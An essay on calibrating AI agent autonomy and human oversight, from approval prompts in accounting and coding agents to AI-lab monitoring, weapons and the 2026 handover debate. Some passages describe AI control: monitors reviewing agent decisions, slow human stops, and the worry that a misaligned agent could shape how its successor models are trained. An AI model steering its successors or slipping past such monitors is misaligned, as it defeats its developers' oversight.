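Suppose a baker asks an agent to put the year's accounts in order. The agent reads 350 invoices and bank records, corrects 50 entries, deletes 8 duplicate files and pays 4 suppliers. Approving all 412 actions at 20 seconds each would take the baker about two hours and twenty minutes, most of it spent on requests to read documents. If the agent can act without approval, it could delete records that the tax office requires or pay the wrong company.

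### From operator to observer

In 2025 Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, each defined by the role left to the user. The table applies them to the baker's accounts.

| User's role | How the work is divided | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs each step | The baker asks for one total at a time |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together | The baker does the wages, the agent the invoices |
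| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge or preferences | The agent asks whether the van was for business |
| Approver | The agent works alone but needs consent for certain actions | The agent asks before it pays anyone |
| Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch and stop it | The baker sees payments in a log |

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe who handles a particular decision. Feng and his co-authors describe a working relationship over a whole task, in which the agent may also choose the steps. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a designer can limit even a very capable agent to answering an operator's requests.

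*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. In the paper's account, a person owns the goal at every level of autonomy. As autonomy rises, the agent goes from carrying out set tasks to breaking the goal into tasks, and eventually to interpreting the goal itself. An agent told to "put the accounts in order" might take that to include chasing unpaid bills, and write to customers although nobody had decided that it should.

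### Sorting actions by their effects

A single agent usually has different levels of autonomy for different actions, depending on whether the action is reversible and how many people it affects.

| Action | Can the baker undo it? | Who feels the effect? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing to undo | Nobody, if the contents stay private | Act freely |
| Correct an entry | Yes, from a saved copy | The baker | Act and log the change |
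| Delete a file | Perhaps not | The baker and the tax office | Ask first |
| Send money | Only if the recipient cooperates | The baker and the supplier | Ask first |

The baker now has 12 requests to review instead of 412. Spending two minutes on each takes 24 minutes, so the baker looks at every payment six times as long as before and still saves nearly two hours. This follows the common rule that human control should grow with the stakes, applied to individual actions. It works here because the baker's attention is limited, and each harmless request the agent no longer sends leaves more of it for the payments.

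The log is useful only if the system also keeps the earlier version of each entry. Designers can also lower the stakes of an action. If the agent moves files to a bin that empties after 30 days, the baker can undo a deletion during that time, and the agent no longer needs to ask first.

Sorting an agent's actions by tool type is too crude, because the same email tool can send a reminder to a baker or an announcement to 4,000 customers.

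### When harmless steps combine

Rules for single actions fail when the harm comes from several steps together. For example, a bakery's AI agent may be allowed to read the customer list freely, and to edit the public web page as long as it logs the change. If it copies the wrong column from the list to the page, it publishes customers' home addresses, even though both steps were allowed. The baker can restore the page in a minute but cannot retrieve any copies other people have made.

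Small payments can add up in the same way. Suppose the baker lets the agent make payments under 50 euros without asking. If the agent mistakes 60 reminders for new bills of 45 euros each, it pays out 2,700 euros without ever asking the baker.

An agent's early edit can also weaken a person's control over a later step, even when that step needs their approval. Suppose the agent misreads an invoice and changes a supplier's bank details, which it only has to log. Later it asks permission to pay that supplier. The baker sees a familiar name and the right amount and approves the payment, which goes to the wrong account.

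Designers can reduce these risks with rules that cover the whole task. They can cap the total an agent may spend in a day, require approval for anything it sends out after it has read private data, and show the edits a request depends on. They can also withhold access to data such as the customer list, so that the agent cannot publish it. Programmers often do this with a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability.

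### What users do with the power to approve

In March 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, still needed the user's approval by default to run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported that month that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and stopped paying close attention over time. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that attention declined, since most of the requests may well have been harmless.

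Better evidence comes from how many dangerous commands users stop. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, August 2026) relays figures that Anthropic had published alongside a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Human review caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and an automated check caught 89 per cent. If their errors are independent, asking a person about every action as well as running the check would raise the number stopped from 890 to about 905 per 1,000 dangerous commands.

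Anthropic published the figures when it made the automated check the default, and a poor result for manual approval supported that change. The AI software company Unless argues, however, that Anthropic had no commercial reason to make human review look bad. People paid to test a product may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a few well-chosen requests for approval plus an automated check look safer than hundreds of requests.

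Users seem to reach a similar arrangement by themselves. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. It also reports that interruptions rise from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns, a turn being one stretch of the agent's work. With experience, then, people move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

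The typical turn in that study lasted about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki, an online summary. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic concluded that users give models less freedom than the models can handle (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). It based that conclusion partly on how hard a task the models can complete. Users also have to consider what happens when an agent fails, which may be a good reason to give it less freedom.

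Users who watch an agent instead of approving its actions have time to interrupt a bad plan that takes ten minutes to unfold. A payment that takes a second goes through before they can react, so they still need a separate rule for actions that quick.

### Where software developers draw the line

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The study placed 1,535 answers from 448 developers on a five-level scale by the most autonomy each answer allowed AI.

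In 74 per cent of the answers, the developer wanted at least to approve the AI's work before it took effect. In another 10 per cent, the developer would let the AI go ahead unless they vetoed it, and in 16 per cent they accepted full automation.

The odds of accepting a higher level varied widely with the type of work. Compared with writing and fixing code, they were 58 per cent lower for design and planning, 67 per cent lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication, and 67 per cent higher for testing, code review and security. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers worry less about this last group because checking is already part of the work.

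The common rule predicts that developers would keep more control over tasks they consider important. The researchers expected this too, but developers' ratings of a task's importance did not predict how much autonomy they accepted. The only task rating that did was identification. Developers kept more control over work they enjoyed and saw as part of who they were. One wanted to keep writing code "because I enjoy coding".

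Stakes may still explain some of the difference between types of work. One developer wrote that in design and planning AI "can support but shouldn't lead, as misalignment here can derail entire projects". Developers who felt more accountable for a task were also less willing to move past one point on the scale, from letting AI suggest ideas to letting it produce the work.

By contrast, developers were more willing to give up the required sign-off on mentally demanding tasks. This is understandable but risky, because mistakes in these tasks may also be the hardest to notice.

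The survey went to 8,000 developers at one company that encourages the use of AI, and fewer than 15 per cent replied. Three language models classified the answers, although two researchers who checked a sample agreed closely with them. The answers also describe what developers want rather than what they do.

The measured factors explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the answers. Adding a baseline for each developer raised this to 49 per cent, so the answers depended heavily on the individual. Developers who were more comfortable with risk accepted more autonomy. This is a reason for a company to set the rules for its most serious actions centrally, because the developer who is comfortable with a risk may not be the person harmed by a mistake.

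### Four kinds of authority inside AI companies

AI companies have gone furthest in using agents, including to develop the next generation of AI. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call the gradual transfer of this work to agents "Handoff". They distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it, setting its direction and authorising major steps.

| Function | What agents do | What people still do |
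|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Write over 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems | Set tasks and correct the agents |
| Reviewing it | Monitor other agents and check their code | Read a tiny, selected share of the records |
| Setting direction | Design experiments within a chosen problem | Choose the problems |
| Authorising | Prepare evidence and options | Decide whether to go ahead |

Work has shifted quickly from people to agents. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's new code as of May 2026. The share had passed 90 per cent by November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked less than its people did before June, but by mid-August worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 by November. These figures measure activity rather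 than progress, since an agent can work for hours on a bad idea.

Anthropic has also tried to measure who leads the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company had Claude rate how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Leading a task means completing most of it from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. Outside checks would help because Claude rated its own role, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let independent evaluators verify such figures.

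Machines now do most of the reviewing too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's live monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from company figures that human safety reviewers see at most one in a million records of agent activity at Anthropic, and between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at OpenAI.

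These shares leave out engineers who check their own agents' work, so someone may still look at most of it. Reviewing a small share could also be enough if the software selects the right records. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the review is enough, because no company has published a test of how many problems its human reviewers catch.

Even when monitoring works, a human veto takes time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

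People still set the direction. OpenAI says that its staff choose research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2026, agents had to find out whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about 18,000 dollars, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

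Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice and had its models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The test favours the models because it includes only moments when the person chose badly. Still, the results show the models' judgement improving, which weakens any argument for human direction that depends on people always having better judgement.

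Authorisation has changed least. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff and safety committees still make the major go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or release a model. OpenAI likewise says that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In the summary of its report, however, Apollo claims that companies are increasingly handing such decisions to agents. It infers this from the 26 per cent of research tasks that Claude leads, but people still approve the results of those tasks.

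### The cost of waiting for people

Companies have a strong reason to delegate more to agents, because people slow the work down. Suppose a research project needs 90 hours of coding and experiments and 10 hours of human decisions. If agents do their part ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours. If they do it a hundred times faster, it takes 10.9 hours, 10 of which are still spent on human decisions. Delegating half of those decisions would have saved 5 per cent of the total time at the original speed, but saves 46 per cent when agents are a hundred times faster.

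Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. A company that waits while its rivals don't may fall behind, and some companies expect an early lead in self-improving AI to last. Speed also has public benefits. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help make AI safer and build defences against dangerous agents.

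The 80 per cent figure probably overstates the loss, since one person can run several agents at once and an idle session costs little. Human input also seems to improve the work. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, but they probably shouldn't all be counted as delay.

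How much waiting slows work also depends on how often a decision arises. An agent that asks for permission every minute and waits ten minutes each time is almost useless. A company that releases four models a year and takes an extra three days over each decision loses 12 days a year. This supports delegating frequent small choices to agents and reserving rare large ones for people, as long as the delay allows people to learn something.

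The large decisions also carry unusual stakes, because a single wrong authorisation could affect every later generation of models. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with goals its developers did not intend could influence how a company trains and tests the next model, and that this more capable model could do the same to its successor. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to automate the whole process safely, though it hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

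### A list of decisions that stay with people

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies disclose which decisions they will not delegate to agents, either to the government or in public safety reports. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for "certain decisions" but has not named them. The candidates include:

- starting an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment
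- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- pausing or continuing work on safety grounds
- retiring or replacing a model

A company would also report any case where an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Such a list would settle who makes these decisions now, but not the wider dispute over whether people should ever hand them over to superintelligent AI.

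I think the list should treat stopping differently from starting. Apollo's examples of decisions to reserve for people include shutting down agents and training runs. But a nuclear reactor's protection system may shut the reactor down without human approval, because an unnecessary stop does little harm. A monitor that could pause a suspicious run would have saved most of the two and a half hours in OpenAI's incident. A person could then decide whether to resume. But only a person should authorise a stop that itself reduces safety, such as switching off a monitor.

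Reserving a decision for people guarantees them only formal authority. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest planting flawed proposals and reporting how many the reviewers reject. This would be harder than planting errors in loan files, because a company may make only a dozen of these reserved decisions a year, too few to measure the rejection rate precisely, and executives who suspect a test are likely to read more carefully than usual.

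AI agents also shape the evidence behind a decision. They already create some of the tests for new models, and filter and summarise the results. An executive who reads only that summary before approving a release depends on the agents much as a loan officer depends on the score. To judge independently, the executive needs someone to examine a sample of the raw results, chosen without the agents.

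## Should some decisions stay with people even where machines decide better?

The referral rule never gives a case to a person who errs more often than the machine. Suppose that software for allocating donated kidneys would save 1,020 patients a year and doctors would save 1,000. By that rule, the software should decide. Anyone who still wants the doctors to decide needs a reason that outweighs saving 20 more patients a year.

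### Someone has to answer for it

One reason to leave some decisions to people is accountability. When a serious decision goes wrong, someone must explain it, make amends and perhaps face punishment. Software can do none of this, so a person should make the decision.

Someone can be accountable for a decision even when a machine makes it, because the people who built, tested and approved the software can answer for it. Putting a person beside the machine can even make accountability worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

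After the Three Mile Island accident, one newspaper ran a headline blaming it "primarily on human error". The operators had shut off pumps they needed. But the control room had no direct gauge for part of the cooling water, so they had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified her, and the company had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charging the safety driver. The driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

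Sometimes people blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the case.

Accountability is a reason to give someone the decision only if they also have the information and power to make it well. For the kidney software, the best person to hold responsible may be whoever approved it after months of tests, rather than a doctor who confirms each match at three in the morning.

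### A hearing from another person

Some people would object to the kidney software even if it were accurate and its makers took responsibility for it. They believe part of respecting people is having their cases judged by a person who can listen to their reasons and perhaps make an exception.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it. Huq nevertheless finds no general justification for a right to a human decision. If Taylor objects to the error, she needs a more accurate check, and an official might make more mistakes than the software. If she objects to having no part in the decision, the law often accepts participation through someone else. The American right to a lawyer,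 for example, mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for them.

Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". If a well-calibrated system estimates that each of 1,000 people has a 20 per cent risk of something, it happens to about 200 of them.

The proposal has limits, some of which Huq acknowledges. It covers decisions that governments make often and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail, but leaves out most trials. People may legitimately object when software decides a question of moral judgement, because prediction is the wrong method for it. Huq also has no complete answer to the view that a state is legitimate only if citizens can take part personally in decisions about themselves.

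A human decision can also be disrespectful, as when insurance doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Europe's version of the right has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and that the law should find other ways to foster human agency. A chance to correct the facts, hear the reasons and ask for an exception would give Taylor most of what she wanted, even if software made the first decision. She would still miss being heard by someone who knows what it is like to need a home. People disagree about how much that is worth, and it would not give a refused applicant a flat.

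### Aims that no accuracy score can settle

Grave decisions often involve conflicting aims. Suppose the kidney software ranks patients by

*years of life gained* + *w* × *years already waited*

Software could rank patients on a waiting list by adding the years of life each would gain to *w* times the years each has waited. One patient would gain 20 years and has just joined the list, while another would gain 12 and has waited six. The first patient ranks higher if *w* is 1 (20 to 18), but the second ranks higher if *w* is 2 (24 to 20). Even perfect predictions of both lifespans would provide no evidence about the right value of *w*, which depends on how much fairness to those who have waited should count against extra years of life.

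People can choose *w* and let the software apply it. This would probably treat patients more consistently than a hundred doctors each applying their own idea of fairness.

But people often discover what they want from a rule by seeing what it does. Suppose a third patient has waited six years, but the records show only one because a hospital lost the first referral. Nobody thought of this when choosing the formula, and most people would want to correct the result. Someone therefore has to review surprising results and be able to change the rule. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) argues that people should both define a system's goals and keep final authority over crucial choices. The conflict between aims is a good reason for people to define the goals, but it justifies keeping final authority only in cases that nobody anticipated when setting them.

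### Keeping the power to change course

Even an excellent system may develop a fault, and people's aims may change. If people have handed over the decision completely, they may by then lack the power or the skill to take it back.

Suppose the kidney software has a 1 per cent chance each year of developing a hidden fault that kills 200 people a year. If doctors can take over within six months, the fault kills 100 people, so the risk adds an average of one death a year. The software still saves 19 more lives a year than the doctors would. If nobody can replace it for 20 years, the fault kills 4,000 people, and the risk adds an average of 40 deaths a year. The software then saves 20 fewer lives a year than the doctors would, even though it makes better decisions almost all the time.

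This is a strong argument for keeping the ability to replace the software, but a weaker one for having doctors make every decision. They may need to make some, since skills fade without practice. Courts face a similar problem. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, discusses a reported Estonian plan for software to settle contract claims of up to 7,000 euros, with an appeal to a human judge. The government later denied having such a plan. If software trained on old judgments decided every case, judges would have few chances to develop the law, so the right to appeal would matter even to people who never used it.

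People can also make bad use of the power to change course. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using software that was highly effective at finding dangerous water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave in to community pressure and went back to relying on human judgement, and it found far fewer of the pipes that way. A legal settlement brought the software back the next year. Flint could correct its mistake because the decision was reversible, but some residents had to wait longer for safe pipes.

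### What worse decisions cost

The argument for letting a machine decide is that if it makes fewer fatal mistakes, choosing people instead means more people die, which is hard to justify to those who would have lived. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of this view cite self-driving cars. They say people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that these cars are safer.

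In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the argument that machines would be an improvement because human judgement is flawed. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A judge's bad mood may lead to a bad sentence, but that doesn't show that software can determine what someone deserves.

This objection has little force when everyone shares the goal and can count the results. Nobody wants a fighter jet to hit the ground, and having a person in control would not make a crash easier for the pilot's family to bear. The objection has more force for a prison sentence, because counting later crimes doesn't show whether the punishment was fair. The kidney software falls between the two, since doctors can count survivors but can't count fairness. A hospital could let the software match patients under a public formula and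 have people review the formula and unusual cases. This would still save most of the 20 lives.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

The British campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over weapons in 2013. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, as more than having a person "in the loop".

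Their account draws on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. It sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

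A system can give the right answers and still fail the tracking condition. Researchers once trained software to tell wolves from huskies, and it learned to look for snow because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised soldiers by the kind of road they usually travelled on could mistake the passengers of a school bus on such a road for soldiers.

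Under the tracing condition, a person can be responsible for an outcome because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely, but is still responsible for having chosen to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander who sends out a weapon without learning its limits can be responsible for what it does an hour later.

Under these conditions, a person's approval may be neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. The Patriot crew who shot down a British jet in 2003 approved the launch, but the software's classification did not track whether the aircraft was an enemy. Auto GCAS takes over a fighter jet without anyone's approval, but it responds to the reasons pilots gave its designers, and several people can answer for how it works.

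Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that a system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad goal. People can also disagree about whose reasons a system should track. A weapon might track the reasons of a general who cares too little about civilians.

### Who may order a machine to kill

People object to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves for three main reasons. The weapons may fail to tell soldiers from civilians, they may leave nobody responsible for a war crime, and it may be wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether someone dies. Better technology could resolve the first objection, and clear lines of command could resolve the second. Neither would satisfy those who hold the third, such as the Holy See.

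Supporters of human control also disagree about when people should exercise it. Some legal scholars want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it begins. Others think careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. A person who decides shortly before an attack has a chance to notice that a bus has stopped beside the target. But a ship's defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a strict rule would need an exception for them.

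American policy is closer to the second view. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt. The word "appropriate" lets the military adjust to the situation but makes a violation hard to prove.

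Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement for a conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. According to Liu and Xu, most participants accept meaningful human control as an ideal but don't agree on what it means, and the United States considers the term too subjective.

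Companies have also tried to set limits. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece, says the US banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 because the company would not allow its AI to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. A supplier's refusal can delay such weapons, but a government can usually find another supplier.

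### Nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification.

The threshold for automatic emergency action, *F*/(*F* + *L*), also supports human control here. The harm from a false activation, *F*, is enormous because a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. The loss prevented, *L*, may be small because launching in response to a real attack would not stop the missiles already on their way. Automatic launch would therefore require near-certainty that an attack is real, which no warning system provides.

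In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. He was right, but his case doesn't show how often other officers would have made the same judgement.

The strongest case for automation is deterrence. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want enemies to believe that retaliation is certain. The Soviet Union responded with Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead, though it reportedly still depended on officers in a bunker.

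Keeping the final order with a president may also not be enough, because a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide depends on what the warning system reports and on the options that staff or software have prepared. The 2022 US nuclear policy review went further than the later statement with China. It committed the US to keeping a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, which covers the warning as well as the launch.

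### What people want when more is at stake

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 143 German students each imagined running a business and chose whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. The algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. Students earned an extra four euros if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

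| Service | Average gravity, out of 10 | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching couples | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

For the three services with the gravest consequences, 51 per cent of people chose the algorithm, compared with 71 per cent for the others. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder about grave decisions and notice that the algorithm had better odds. They call the result a tragedy because people rejected the better option more often when the stakes were highest.

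The patients and passengers were imaginary, and the students had the same four euros at stake each time, so the experiment may show what feels proper more than what people would do for a sick relative. An earlier study by Renier and colleagues found that how serious an algorithm's mistake was made no difference. The students may also have had reasons that the success rates didn't reflect, such as wanting someone to be held responsible for a mistake.

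A survey of 150 Americans suggests that people care how a decision is reached. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked them to choose among three equally accurate kinds of AI. One reasoned like a person, one explained itself but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one could not explain itself. Clear majorities preferred the humanlike AI in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, the allocation of medical resources and military targeting. The wording slightly favoured that answer, describing the humanlike AI as reasoning like "a thoughtful, informed person". The survey also didn't offer a human decision-maker as an option, so the answers don't show that people would accept an AI in these roles at all.

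The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may one day demand that governments use AI for decisions they now want officials to make. A government could lose public trust if it ignores the current preference for officials, but writing that preference permanently into law could make a later switch to AI harder.

### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported for the news site Axios that some people at Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The report cited Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

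Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek). Dean Ball, another OpenAI executive, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus"*, quotes Ball as saying that people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

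Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that a society should not give up its legitimacy or self-determination to become more efficient or secure. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Automating such tasks "will save a lot of lives", he wrote (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

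The two sides' public positions are closer than their quarrel suggests, since both say that people should govern and both sell AI that does more and more of the work. Amodei's distinction is useful for a car, where the passenger chooses the destination, but it is harder to apply to an economy. In a 2024 essay he described a possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. Making each payment could count as a task, but deciding what to reward is governing, and in that future the AI systems would do both.

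People could also lose control without handing it over. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Parliaments and presidents would still have formal authority, but over systems they could not understand.

### A code that puts human control first

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei in the dispute, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). In September his division had published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. THE Journal, an education technology publication, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy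 and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose a hospital's AI agent calculates that a patient needs a drug within ten minutes. The hospital requires a doctor's signature, and no doctor answers. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the agent must not order the drug, and if its calculation is right, the patient may die. But a hospital that lets the agent ignore the rule whenever it is confident has no protection when the agent is confident and wrong. The hospital can avoid much of this conflict by deciding in advance which drugs the agent may order when nobody answers.
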